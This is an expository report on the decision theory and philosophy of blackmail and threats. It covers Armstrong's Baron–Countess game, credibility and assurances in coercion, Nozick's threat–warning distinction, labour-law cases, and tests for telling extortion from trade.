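# Strategic Blackmail and Indiscriminate Threats: Is the Distinction Fundamental?

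## How a threat works and three kinds of harmful agent

A threat is a declared plan to harm someone who does not comply with a demand. Kidnappers, ransomware gangs and nuclear powers all make threats, and since the 1950s economists, philosophers and scholars of war have tried to explain how threats work and how a target should respond. They often distinguish between agents by how they choose their victims. Some agents choose a victim because they expect that victim to give in. Others threaten everyone, however likely each person is to give in, and others do the harm whatever the response. Many people feel that a target should treat the first kind differently, because a firm refusal might deter an agent who looks for victims likely to give in, but seems wasted on one who doesn't. Writers disagree about whether a real difference justifies that feeling.

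In everyday English, blackmail is a threat to reveal a secret, while extortion is the broader term for getting something from someone by threats. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion*, a reference page on the forum that hosted much of the decision-theoretic debate, follows that usage but notes that people often discuss the two together. Decision theorists tend to use "blackmail" for any extortion by threat, and this report does the same from here on.

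### The Baron and the Countess

In *The Blackmail Equation*, Stuart Armstrong (2010) describes a small game that shows how a threat works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, had presented the game at a workshop. A Baron and a Countess have had an affair. If it comes out, each loses 100 units of utility (a number for how good or bad an outcome is for a person). If the Countess pays the Baron hush money, 10 units pass from her to him. If she pays nothing and he says nothing, both stay at zero.

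The Countess can pay or refuse. The Baron acts after her, so he can choose a rule that covers both cases. There are four such rules, which Armstrong calls tactics. The table shows the Countess's payoff under each tactic, her best reply, and the resulting outcome for both of them.

| The Baron's tactic | Her payoff if she pays | Her payoff if she refuses | Her best reply | Result (Baron, Countess) |
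|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: reveal only if refused | −10 | −100 | Pay | (10, −10) |
| Reveal regardless | −110 | −100 | Refuse | (−100, −100) |
| Never reveal | −10 | 0 | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| Reveal only if paid | −110 | 0 | Refuse | (0, 0) |

Only blackmail earns the Baron anything. If he means to reveal regardless, he will do her as much harm as the blackmailer threatens, but she has no reason to pay, since paying only takes her from −100 to −110. If he will never reveal, she loses nothing by keeping her 10 units. Revealing only if paid is also a possible rule, though a perverse one, and she would obviously refuse to pay. She pays the blackmailer because the harm depends on her choice, and the amount of harm matters only if it does.

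The Baron chooses among his four tactics by working out how she would respond to each if she took it as settled. This works only if he moves after her, he can bind himself to the tactic beforehand, and she believes he has done so. Armstrong calls this position a "superior epistemic vantage". Whether a target has to concede it is a separate dispute about refusal.

### Why she might not believe him

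Suppose the Countess refuses. The Baron can now reveal the affair, which leaves him 100 worse off and gains him nothing, or keep quiet and lose nothing. If he is free to choose at that point, he will keep quiet. The Countess can work this out in advance, so she refuses and the threat fails. This is the problem of credibility, which arises whenever carrying out a threat would leave the person who made it worse off.

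In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he gave in March 1959, Daniel Ellsberg treated as central the problem that threats are hard to believe, because carrying them out usually harms the threatener or is irrational. His game has the same structure as Armstrong's, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then punishes or accepts. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat believable: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear to be irrational. He noted that appearing irrational is easiest for someone who really is, and gave Hitler as an example.

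The binding step, which the literature calls a commitment, ties an agent to a later action that it would otherwise not want to take. Some critics think that theories of deterrence assume commitment too readily. Zagare (2023) objects that classical deterrence theory assumes players who are rational when others deter them and irrational when they do the deterring. This objection is fair against a theory that does not explain the change. It is weaker against Armstrong's model, which explicitly assumes the Baron's commitment, though one can still ask how a real Baron could make that commitment.

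If he does have it, the harm he would suffer by carrying out a threat seems not to matter, because he never has to carry out a threat that works. Armstrong points out that the Baron could add burning down his own palace to the plan without making himself any worse off. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), writing on brinkmanship in the Cuban missile crisis, explain that real threateners hold back because a threat may fail or the threatened action may happen by accident. Either risk gives a strategist reason to choose the smallest threat that will work.

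Armstrong's numbers show how strong that pressure is. Let q be the chance that the Countess pays. A committed Baron expects 10q − 100(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If he would lose 1,000 instead of 100 by carrying out the threat, q must be above 99 per cent. In general, a committed threatener who would gain d from payment and lose c by doing the harm should make the threat only if the chance of payment is above c/(c + d).

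The threshold is not always so high. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay from research on preventing large-scale future suffering, describes a case in which Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys $10,000 of his money at a cost to herself of $500. If money counts as utility, as the essay assumes, she comes out ahead when Bob's chance of paying is better than one in three. The essay then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money. If he is certain to press it in reply, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, and she needs a chance of payment above five in seven. If carrying out the threat cost her nothing, she could profit from any chance of payment at all. The cost of carrying out a threat therefore affects how carefully a threatener has to choose whom to threaten.

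### What paying buys

To have a reason to pay, the Countess must believe both the threat and that paying will prevent the harm. Her reason for believing the second is called the assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, trace the point to Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to found the theory of threats. "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only together with the unspoken "and if you stop I won't". Telling someone that you intend to shoot whatever he does, Schelling wrote, "gives him no choice".

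Both beliefs fit into one rule for a single encounter. Let L be the loss that the target suffers if the harm happens, d the price of complying, pR the chance of harm after refusal and pC the chance of harm after compliance. Refusing then has an expected cost of pR × L, and complying has an expected cost of d + pC × L. Complying is the cheaper course only when

d < (pR − pC) × L.

With d = 10 and L = 100, the Countess should pay if pR − pC is more than 0.1. Blackmail sets pR at 1 and pC at 0, so the gap is 1 and she pays. The gap is zero under "reveal regardless" and "never reveal", so she refuses. It is −1 under "reveal only if paid", so she also refuses, because paying would cause the harm she fears.

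Suppose she is uncertain what the Baron will do, and puts the chance of exposure at 60 per cent if she refuses and 45 per cent if she pays. Her expected loss is 60 if she refuses and 10 + 45 = 55 if she pays, so she should pay, although she is still quite likely to be exposed. If the second figure rises to 55 per cent, her expected loss from paying is 65 and she should refuse, even though the chance of exposure if she refuses has not changed. If the two chances are equal, paying does not reduce the risk, so the right-hand side of the rule is zero and no positive price is worth paying, however terrible or certain the harm.

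Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* reconstructs Ellsberg's version of this rule from his lectures. In December 1958 a woman in a New York bank passed the teller a note saying that she had acid in a glass and would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. He gave her $3,420. Casselman puts the teller's loss from complying at 20 and his loss from the acid at 100, so he should comply if he thinks the chance that she will throw it if he refuses is greater than 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called that figure the critical risk. It is the rule above with pC set to zero, which assumes that the woman would leave quietly once she had the bag, though the teller had only the note to go on. If he had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that she would throw the acid even after he complied, the critical risk would have been 50 per cent.

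Much of the study of international coercion shared Ellsberg's emphasis on the threat, which Cebul and colleagues set out to correct. They argue that power has two effects. A stronger state is more likely to carry out its threats, which raises pR, but it is also more likely to make a second demand after the target has met the first, which raises pC. Whether extra strength helps depends on which rises faster. A record of leaving compliant targets alone should lower pC without changing pR.

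They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative US sample of 1,028 people. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu (Senkaku) Islands and threatens to pressure American forces if the United States refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. They then asked how likely China was to contest the American presence if the United States refused and if it gave in. These two answers approximate each respondent's pR and pC.

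The results matched the argument's predictions. Chinese superiority made the threat more credible and reduced the credibility of the assurance by about half as much. A record of restraint made the assurance more credible, had no detectable effect on the threat, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Superiority also made them less willing to resist on balance, because in this scenario it affected the credibility of the threat more than that of the assurance. The effects are not large. China's record alone accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how firmly people wanted to resist, and members of the public imagining a crisis are in a different position from ministers in one. Still, the study directly measures belief in both the threat and the assurance, which is rarely possible with historical cases.

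Iraq shows the difficulty. Cebul and colleagues cite the argument that Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he expected Washington to remove him anyway. The rule supports this argument, because pC would have been close to pR. They also note some evidence that he expected other powers to restrain the United States. In that case he would have doubted the threat itself, which also leads to refusal.

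Strong states succeed in coercion only about a third of the time, which Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, attributes mainly to targets' fear that they will be punished even if they comply. Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, give assurances a more limited role. In their model, threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only where war would result without them. The payment rule is consistent with both positions. If a target never suspected that it would be punished even if it complied, pC is already near zero and an assurance is unnecessary.

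The rule covers only one encounter. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that paying may lead other people to threaten you, so the total loss from giving in can be far larger than the sum demanded. One can include that loss in d, but then d depends on who is watching and how they choose their victims, which the rule doesn't explain.

### Two meanings of "indiscriminate"

People who call a threatener indiscriminate may mean either that it does the harm regardless of what the target does, or that it threatens everyone regardless of how it expects them to respond. These meanings are easy to confuse, and arguments about blackmail go wrong when people confuse them, so it helps to ask separately whether each applies to a given agent.

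After an agent makes a demand, whether it does the harm may depend on how the target responds. The gap between pR and pC measures how much it depends on the response. A target deciding whether to pay in a single encounter needs to know this gap and very little else.

Whether an agent makes a threat at all may depend on how it expects the target to respond. A Baron who follows the arithmetic above threatens a Countess only if he thinks she is more than 91 per cent likely to pay. Another Baron might send the same letter to every countess in the country, however likely each was to pay. The first reader to comment on Armstrong's post saw that this could matter, and distinguished blackmailers who would not threaten a committed refuser from those who would do so anyway.

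The answers can come apart. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, gives a rough illustration. A press account that Schneier, in *On the Evolution of Ransomware*, quotes describes attackers who used to hit many individuals for small sums and later moved to planned attacks on fewer, larger victims. The demand had the same form throughout, pay or suffer the consequences. What changed was the care that went into choosing whom to attack. (The illustration is only rough because a gang may choose a large company for its wealth, without any view on whether it is the sort of company that gives in.)

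Three kinds of agent come out of the two questions. The classification is this report's own, and so are the names.

- A **targeted blackmailer** threatens only those it expects to pay, and does the harm only if refused. Its conduct depends on the target at both points.
- An **indiscriminate threatener** threatens everyone, whatever it expects of them, and does the harm only if refused.
- An **unconditional harmer** does the harm whether or not the target complies.

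The third kind, the unconditional harmer, includes a swindler who targets people likely to pay, collects the money and then does the harm anyway. Although he chooses his victims carefully, paying him does not prevent the harm. A pure bluffer, who never does the harm, belongs to none of the three kinds.

Armstrong's payoffs show what the Countess gets from each kind of agent if she always pays on demand and if she always refuses. The figures hold if the targeted blackmailer predicts her correctly and the unconditional harmer also asks for money.

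| | Countess who always pays | Countess who always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted blackmailer | −10 | 0 |
| Indiscriminate threatener | −10 | −100 |
| Unconditional harmer | −110 | −100 |

To the Countess, the indiscriminate threatener is no different from the targeted blackmailer if she pays, and is effectively an unconditional harmer if she refuses. A reputation for refusing protects her only from the targeted blackmailer, and it does so before any demand arrives, a stage the payment rule doesn't cover.

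The three agents in the table may differ in kind, in which case a target has reason to answer them differently even when they make the same demand in the same words. Or they may all follow rules of one general sort, each taking some facts about the target into account and ignoring others. The name "blackmailer" would then mark only where in the sequence an agent responds to such facts.

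## The view that the agent's purpose makes the difference

One could defend a difference in kind by appealing to the purpose of the harm. The Baron plans to expose the affair only because he expects the prospect of exposure to make the Countess pay. An editor who printed the same story to sell newspapers would hurt her just as much, but not to change her behaviour. On this view, the Baron makes a threat and the editor doesn't, whatever either of them tells her beforehand. The idea has a long tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinkers have commonly understood coercion as the use of a certain kind of power for a purpose, such as gaining an advantage, punishing non-compliance or imposing one's will.

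### Threats and warnings

Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, developed the idea in his 1969 essay "Coercion". A university handout on the essay, also called *Coercion* (2026), reconstructs his reasoning. Nozick started from a definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, on which a coercer makes his threat to get the target to comply. He thought this too strict. In the handout's example, a robber threatens to kill his victim unless he hands over his money, but has bet that the victim will refuse. The robber hopes for a refusal and will kill if he gets one. If the victim hands over the money, the robber has still coerced him.

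Nozick therefore defined a threat by the purpose of the harm instead of the purpose of the demand. Someone makes a threat if part of his reason for deciding to do the harm is that it would make refusing worse for the target. Someone who gives a warning may describe a harm that makes refusing just as bad, but he has other reasons for deciding to do the harm.

The handout applies this to an employer who announces that his plant will close if the workers vote to unionise.

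| What the employer would prefer if the union won | Why he announces the closure | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| To stay open, but he has committed himself to closing | To deter a union vote | Threat |
| No preference | To deter a union vote | Threat |
| To close | To deter a union vote | Perhaps a warning, but disputed |
| To close | Only to inform the workers | Warning |

The disputed employer tells the workers he would close because he wants to influence their vote, but he would close anyway, for other reasons. A teacher is in the same position when she tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. She wants to make him work, but she wouldn't fail him in order to deter laziness. On the handout's reading, Nozick thought that she was giving a warning. The handout adds that critics may find the distinction unstable once the speaker is trying to change behaviour. But nearly everyone who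 gives a warning is trying to change behaviour, so if the motive for speaking decided whether a statement was a threat or a warning, hardly any statements would count as warnings.

Schelling (1980) draws a similar line in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, though he uses the word "threat" for both kinds of case. When someone says that he will fight if attacked, or cut his price if a competitor does, his threat is "no more than a communication" of his own incentives. Like the Baron, someone who threatens to ram a car that won't give way, or to call a costly strike over a few cents, has no incentive to carry out the threat unless he creates one by committing himself.

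That last step is a problem for a test based on incentives alone. A union that has staked its reputation on striking now has a real incentive to strike, and when it announces the strike, it truthfully reports what it will do. To still count the announcement as a threat, we have to consider how the union acquired the incentive. It did so in order to change the employer's choice, so Schelling's distinction seems to depend on something like Nozick's.

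### Why a target might care

Schelling's remarks on communication suggest a practical reason for drawing the line. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he can't find at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't reach the family. Schelling even mentions a law, which he calls "perhaps impractical", that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. People who are out of reach before a threatener commits himself may never be threatened, but being out of reach doesn't protect them from the harm described in a warning.

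Suppose workers gain 10 from a union if the plant stays open, lose 50 if it closes, and stay at zero without a union. If the employer would close a unionised plant for his own reasons, workers who don't hear from him vote for the union and end up at −50. A warning leads them to vote no, which leaves them 50 better off. If he would rather stay open and plans to close only to frighten them, workers he can't reach get their union and keep their jobs, for a gain of 10. If they hear the threat and believe it, they vote no and lose that gain. Workers should therefore want to hear from the first employer but not the second, even if both would send the same letter.

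A moral argument also supports this view. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, compares a bluff with a deliberately false warning about harm from some other source. Neither speaker will do any harm, and both deceive the hearer about a danger. But Anderson argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than the false warning, and wrongful in a different way. If Anderson is right, there is something objectionable about using the prospect of harm to pressure someone, beyond the harm and the lie.

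White (2017) argues in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* that a coercer makes the target responsible for ensuring that the coercer does what he ought to do anyway. If Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or be beaten up, Brown becomes responsible for preventing Green from assaulting him. The Countess has no such responsibility if the editor will print the story whatever she does.

White's examples also show that a threat's purpose does not by itself make it wrongful. A basketball coach threatens latecomers with extra laps, and a car buyer threatens to go elsewhere unless the dealer includes a warranty. Both are trying to get someone to do something, and neither does wrong. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee over late reports but may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would mind that less, because she is entitled to fire him but not to damage his car. A target may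 therefore be able to tell from the speaker's purpose that he faces a threat, but not that the threat is wrongful, still less that he should refuse it.

### How a court draws the line

American labour law applies the distinction to employers. In *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969), the US Supreme Court considered a company president who had repeatedly told his employees that unionising might lead to plant closures and lost jobs. (The NLRB is the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law on union elections.) The Court held that an employer may predict the effects of a union if he relies on objective fact and describes "demonstrably probable consequences beyond his control". If he implies that he might act on his own initiative, for reasons unrelated to economic necessity, he is making a threat of retaliation, which the law doesn't protect. The Court ruled against the president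 because he had assumed that the union would have to strike, though it had not yet made any demands, and because his company had no basis for blaming unions for other closures in the area.

This is Nozick's distinction in a form that an outsider can check. The judges didn't need to know what the president was thinking, because they could ask what facts supported his forecast. But this test doesn't always give the same result as Nozick's distinction. An employer who honestly intends to close an unprofitable unionised plant, but has kept no figures, may lose in court although his closure has no coercive purpose. The Court also allowed an employer to report a decision he had already made to close if the union won. Read literally, that would protect the employer in the table who would rather stay open but has committed himself to closing purely as a deterrent, because he is accurately reporting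 a decision he has already made.

### Changing the game or describing it

Schiller's *Is that a threat?* focuses on what the speaker does in speaking. He represents a social situation as a game, a set of moves with payoffs that the players accept as current. In his example, Biggs is standing by the last slice of pizza. If he takes it, he gets 5 and Wedge gets nothing, and if he leaves it, Wedge gets 3. Wedge says that she will punch him if he takes it. If he believes her, taking the slice now gets him −10, so he leaves it. For Schiller, the point of a threat is to get a player to accept a shift into a new game like this one, whereas a warning gives a player information about the game he is already in.

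This explains a difference that purpose doesn't obviously capture. If Luke tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Biggs learns the same fact, and Luke may be just as keen to save the pizza. Yet Luke has usually only warned him, because Luke doesn't control whether Wedge throws the punch. Control also matters in Schiller's two bridge cases. Someone who calls out that a rope bridge will break if you cross is warning you, but someone who calls out "If you cross I'll push you!" must still choose whether to push once you start across. Schiller supposes that this second speaker already believes he will push and had expected you to know it, which makes it unclear whether he is informing you of a settled fact or creating a new one. When Schiller informally asked people whether a sign reading "Trespassers will be shot" is a threat or a warning, opinions were mixed.

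He also doubts that the right intention is enough to make an utterance a threat, and he allows that people can threaten without meaning to. His account therefore only partly supports the purpose view. It has trouble with the sadist, whom he lists as a credible threatener because the sadist really would enjoy the violence. If the sadist always preferred to do the harm, the sadist seems to be describing a game that already existed, which by Schiller's slogan is a warning rather than a threat.

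### A definition drawn from fiction

Readers of Yudkowsky's fiction, chiefly the serial *Planecrash*, have drawn from it a decision-theoretic definition of a threat as a plan to minimise someone else's utility on purpose. Under this definition, releasing a secret to hurt someone counts, but building a road through someone's house because going round would cost slightly more doesn't, however much the owner objects.

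"Minimise" is too strong, because the Baron doesn't look for the worst thing he could do to the Countess. "Deliberately lower" would be closer. "On purpose" is harder to define. One reader objected that a program's source code "just does stuff". Another suggested that an agent harms you on purpose if it acts as it does because you would dislike the result. Suppose someone builds an interstellar highway through your planet. He is lowering your utility on purpose if he would have gone round had you not minded, but not if he would have taken that route whether or not you minded.

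Even with this repair, the definition counts too many things as threats. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. *Planecrash* recommends rejecting unfair splits often enough that proposing them isn't profitable. If the proposer keeps $7 and a fair share is $5, the responder should accept less than five times in seven, so that the proposer expects less than $5. The responder gives up money only because the proposer will mind losing it, so by the definition she is making a threat. Readers who discuss the strategy regard it as a reasonable defence, and they noticed this problem but did not agree on an answer. One could exempt her because she is defending a fair share, but the exemption would rest on fairness instead of purpose.

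### The landlord, the mixed motive and the car bomber

The purpose view gives a good account of a landlord who evicts tenants for non-payment so that he can let the flat to someone who will pay. "Pay or leave" has the form of a threat, and the tenant may be as frightened of it as of any blackmailer. But the landlord would want the flat back even if the eviction didn't trouble her at all, so he is giving a warning. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) describes a different landlord, building on an example by the philosopher James Shaw. Fred tells his tenant Lucy that he will evict her unless she starts looking for a new job, though he doesn't care what job she has. If Fred has no use for the empty flat, the eviction serves only to put pressure on Lucy, so he is making a threat, even though she would lose the same thing as the first tenant.

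Mixed motives are harder for this view. Suppose closing a plant would cost an employer 30 and running it with a union would cost him 50. He would close a unionized plant for that reason alone, but he also likes the thought that the prospect will frighten the workers, and this becomes one of his reasons. By Nozick's test he is making a threat, since worsening the workers' alternative need only be *part* of his reason. Now suppose running the plant with a union would cost him only 20. He would save money by keeping it open, and he plans to close it only because the announcement may defeat the union. That is also a threat by Nozick's test, but the workers' position is very different, because a union vote would no longer have closed the plant if he had never thought of frightening anyone. One could separate the two employers by requiring the coercive purpose to be decisive. But a purpose is decisive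 if the agent would have acted differently without it, which is already a claim about what he would otherwise do.

In a forum discussion of blackmail, one participant imagined a man who enjoys blowing up cars and asks for $10,000 to leave yours alone. His purpose in making the demand is to get the money, but the explosion isn't a means of getting it, since he would like to blow up the car anyway. By Nozick's test, he is warning you and offering to sell you his restraint. Schelling would have to say that he is merely communicating his incentives. The participant insisted both that the man is blackmailing you and that he would prefer to blow up the car.

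A defender of the purpose view can accept the odd result and point to two differences between this man and an ordinary blackmailer. If the explosion is worth $4,000 to him, he won't take less than that to forgo it, whereas the Baron would be better off keeping quiet even if he were paid nothing. And if your car is worth $15,000 to you, his demand leaves you $5,000 better off, as a warning would, because he would otherwise have destroyed the car without asking.

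The alternative is to classify the car bomber by his purpose in making the demand, which makes him a blackmailer. But then the landlord who says "pay or leave" because he hopes for the rent is one too, and so is the employer who would close anyway and says so to win the vote. People probably call the car bomber a blackmailer because he has no right to blow up the car, while the landlord has a right to his flat. This is White's point about the tyres. Ordinary usage seems to depend on entitlement as well as purpose, so a definition based on purpose alone will sometimes differ from it.

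The car bomber also shows that classifying agents by purpose doesn't fully match the three kinds of agent distinguished earlier. If he approaches every car owner he meets and spares those who pay, he behaves exactly like an indiscriminate threatener. Someone who threatened every owner purely for the money, and always carried out his threats, would treat you the same way.

### Purpose without counterfactuals

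The readers who tried to define "on purpose" ended up asking what an agent would do if you didn't mind the harm, and the decisive-motive test also relies on a hypothetical question. Perhaps one could avoid such questions by looking at how the agent actually reached its decision. If the minutes of a board meeting list "this will frighten the union" among the reasons for closing, we can tell that the directors had a coercive purpose without asking what they would have decided in other circumstances.

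Suppose that the board had two reasons for its plan, that it expected losses and that it wanted to frighten the workers, and that either would have been enough. If one had been missing, the plan would have been the same, so a simple counterfactual test would imply that neither was a reason. That seems false, because the directors acted for both. An agent's purpose therefore can't be just a matter of what would have happened if one consideration had been missing.

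But the board's reasons, as recorded in the minutes, matter to the workers at that plant only as evidence of whether it would close if they couldn't be frightened. Many agents leave no minutes, and some may not deliberate in a way others could describe. If the agent is a program that maps situations to actions, it is hard to see what its purpose could be apart from a pattern in what it would do in other situations.

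## The view that dependence on the target's policy makes the difference

If an agent's purpose comes down to what it would do in other situations, a target can ask about those situations directly, without finding out what the agent was thinking. The most useful situation to ask about is one in which everybody knows that she never pays. A blackmailer who knew this about the Countess would have no reason to write to her, but an editor who wanted to sell newspapers would print the story anyway. On this view, the blackmailer differs from the editor because his plans depend on her policy, the rule she has fixed in advance for how to respond.

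### The known-refuser test

Writers on decision-theory forums proposed the idea as a way to tell extortion from trade. One suggested that in extortion the target is better off if others know she won't respond, while in trade she is better off if others know she will. The same test appears in the discussion of *Implicit extortion*, an essay on how agents that learn by trial and error can be made to pay without receiving an explicit demand. A critic there objected that people only pay when they expect to do better by paying, whether they are buying a hamburger for $5 or handing over $60 to stop someone locking their storage unit.

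That is true once the demand has arrived, but the test looks at an earlier point. A burger stand is more likely to open near people who buy burgers, which is good for them. A man with padlocks is more likely to turn up where people pay him to go away, which isn't. The essay itself relies on this difference in timing. Paying a committed extortionist usually has the best consequences in the single case, but a policy of paying extortionists is a bad mistake, because someone who would pay attracts extortion. (What a target should do if a threat arrives despite her policy is a separate question.)

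The test separates two employers whom Nozick's definition treated alike. One would close a unionised plant anyway to save money, and the other would close it only to frighten the workers. If each knows that his workers will vote for a union whatever they hear, the first still closes the plant and his workers lose their jobs, but the second has no reason to plan a closure, so his workers get their union and keep their jobs. Only the second employer's workers are better off with a reputation for stubbornness, so by this test only he is extorting them.

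### Three agents, two policies

We can make the test exact by comparing the target's expected payoff under two policies. V(refuse) is her expected payoff if others know she always refuses, and V(pay) is her expected payoff if they know she always pays. Under the test, a case counts as extortion if V(refuse) is higher and as trade if V(pay) is higher.

As before, d is the price of complying and L the loss from the harm. Let m be the chance that a known payer receives a demand, and let hR and hP be the chances that a known refuser and a known payer suffer the harm. Then V(refuse) = −hR × L and V(pay) = −m × d − hP × L, so the verdict is extortion when

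m × d > (hR − hP) × L.

This looks like the payment rule from the Baron's game, but there the chances applied only after a demand had arrived. Here they also cover the possibility that the threatener leaves her alone. With the same price of 10 and harm of 100, the test gives these results for the Countess's payoffs from the three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Known refuser's payoff | Known payer's payoff | Chance of harm (refuser / payer) | Verdict |
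|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted blackmailer who predicts perfectly | 0 | −10 | 0 / 0 | Extortion |
| Indiscriminate threatener | −100 | −10 | 1 / 0 | Trade |
| Unconditional harmer who also pockets payments | −100 | −110 | 1 / 1 | Extortion |

The verdict on the targeted blackmailer is what one would hope for, but the other two are odd.

Someone who threatens every countess in the country with exposure is hardly trading with them, because the Countess's policy affects only what happens after his letter arrives, not whether it arrives. In this respect he is like the weather. The critic in the *Implicit extortion* discussion compared paying up with carrying an umbrella, and the reply was that a threat comes because somebody expects you to change your behaviour, whereas rain doesn't depend on whether you own an umbrella. But people who always carry umbrellas do better than people who never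 do, so comparing payoffs alone would make the rain a trading partner too. To exclude both the rain and the indiscriminate threatener, one has to ask separately whether the target's policy affects the chance of a demand. With a real trader it does, since sellers look for buyers.

The unconditional harmer gets the verdict "extortion" because a known refuser is 10 better off than a known payer, but that difference is only the fee. If he never asked for money, both payoffs would be −100 and the test would give no verdict. The total payoff doesn't separate the fee from the harm, so the chance of harm has to be considered alongside it. That chance is zero under either policy with the targeted blackmailer, and a reputation for refusing spares the Countess a demand. With the unconditional harmer it is one under either policy, and her reputation only stops him from also cheating her out of the fee.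 If she knew only that both were extortionists, she might think that refusing to pay kept her safe from both.

Whether the indiscriminate threatener counts as an extortionist also depends on whose policy we imagine changing. If one countess becomes known for refusing, the Baron still sends the letters, but if all of them do, a Baron who writes for money loses his whole income and may stop. In that case refusers get 0, and he counts as an extortionist.

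In a case from the forum discussions, a photographer takes pictures of adulterous couples and sells the pictures back to them. He doesn't go looking for such couples. But photographers who work elsewhere make no profit and change jobs, so the only ones left are those who happen to work where couples meet in secret. He would still be there if one couple were known for refusing to pay, but if no couple ever paid, he would have changed jobs too. The policy of couples in general therefore explains why he is there, while his purpose and the policy of any one couple do not.

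### When the prediction is imperfect

Real blackmailers make mistakes about who will pay. Suppose one of them sends demands to 90 per cent of known payers and 30 per cent of known refusers, and always carries out his threat if refused, in which case the target loses 100. If he asks for 10, a known payer expects to lose 9 and a known refuser 30, so the verdict is trade, although he is three times as likely to target a known payer. If he asks for 60 and chooses his targets in exactly the same way, a known payer expects to lose 54 and a known refuser still expects to lose 30, so the verdict is extortion.

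In general, a known refuser does better than a payer only if her chance of receiving a threat is less than d/L times the payer's. With a price of 10, she must receive threats less than a tenth as often as the payer. The fraction d/L is Ellsberg's critical risk, applied here to the chance that a threatener appears.

This is the right calculation for someone choosing what reputation to build. Against the blackmailer who asks for 10, a reputation for refusing loses the target more than it saves. The calculation is less satisfactory as an account of what kind of agent the blackmailer is, because he could turn from an extortionist into a trader by lowering his price. A defender of the view would do better to say that the 90 per cent and the 30 per cent make him a targeted blackmailer, and that the payoffs only determine whether a target can make use of that fact. But then the difference is a matter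 of degree, from the blackmailer who never troubles a refuser to the one who troubles everyone equally. The participant who restated the test in the *Implicit extortion* discussion seemed content with that, allowing that these aren't natural kinds and that the line between them is a bit blurry.

### What the other side would do, and what it would prepare

In his 2010 post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, Vladimir Nesov asked whether blackmail has any place as a basic concept in decision theory, and two readers proposed related tests for it. One, posting as MBlume, suggested that blackmail would be easy to identify by comparing what the other player does with what he would do if he didn't think you could respond to incentives.

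MBlume applied this to another reader's case, in which a bystander will rescue a drowning child from a pond only if you give him $1,000. If he would have rescued the child for nothing had he thought you couldn't respond to incentives, he is blackmailing you. Clippy, the forum's stock example of a machine that cares only about paperclips, would have let the child drown in that situation, so if the bystander is Clippy, the $1,000 is a fair trade. The known-refuser test gives the same results, because the first bystander would rescue the child for someone who never pays and Clippy wouldn't.

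The tests give different results for the unconditional harmer. He would hurt a target who couldn't respond to incentives just as readily as one who could, so by MBlume's test the harm isn't part of any blackmail. Only his request for money depends on how he expects her to respond. This describes him better than just calling what he does "extortion". But MBlume's test doesn't help with the indiscriminate threatener, who by definition writes to people regardless of how he expects them to respond.

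The car bomber from the same discussion counts as a trader by both tests. He would blow up the car of a man who could never be persuaded to pay, and an owner who values her car at more than his price is better off if the bomber knows she would pay.

SilasBarta, another reader, thought the two situations differ only in what you would like the other party to do next. Cooperating with a blackmailer makes him more likely to spend resources on digging up dirt about you or kidnapping people you love, while cooperating with a trader makes him more likely to spend them on goods you may want. A further reader of Nesov's post wrote that you want the threatener to pick someone else and the trader to pick you. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly holds that extortion and bargaining have the same basic payoff structure, but that giving in to extortion brings more threats, while a successful bargain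 encourages others to offer you deals from which both sides gain.

SilasBarta's version seems to depend on there being a next time. One reader objected that people can also try to blackmail someone with only one secret worth paying to keep. If nobody else hears that she paid, her payment leads to no more digging. But the blackmailer may have dug up the secret because he expected her to pay, in which case a reputation for refusing would have stopped him. Nesov suggested reading the test as being about the target's influence on whether the offer is made at all, and SilasBarta agreed.

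### Digging up dirt

Expenditure of this kind is central to an argument in law and economics. *Blackmail* (Ginsburg and Shechtman 1993), written in 1979, tries to explain why the law forbids selling silence about something the seller is free to publish. Ginsburg and Shechtman imagine a man who works out that $200 of research will uncover something his target will pay $300 to keep quiet. If the law lets him sell his silence, he does the research, collects the money and keeps the secret. He is $100 better off, but the $200 has produced nothing. They argue that no sensible planner would tolerate an industry devoted to "digging up dirt, at real resource cost, and then reburying it".

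Ginsburg and Shechtman then add a newspaper that would pay $200 for the story. Suppose the research costs $180. The man would do it for the newspaper's money alone, so he would have found the secret whether or not he could make the target pay. They would therefore let him ask the target for up to $200. If he could ask for $300, he would also profit from research costing $250, which no newspaper would fund. Their test is whether he would have gathered the information if he could not charge more for silence than the newspaper would pay for the story.

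The argument also applies to threats that don't involve secrets. Suppose a man plans a garden fence that will spoil his neighbour's view. Extra height gives him more privacy up to a point, beyond which he only pays for more timber. Ginsburg and Shechtman would let him threaten to build up to that height, because he would want a fence that high whoever lived next door. He would want a higher one only if he had a neighbour who might pay him not to build it.

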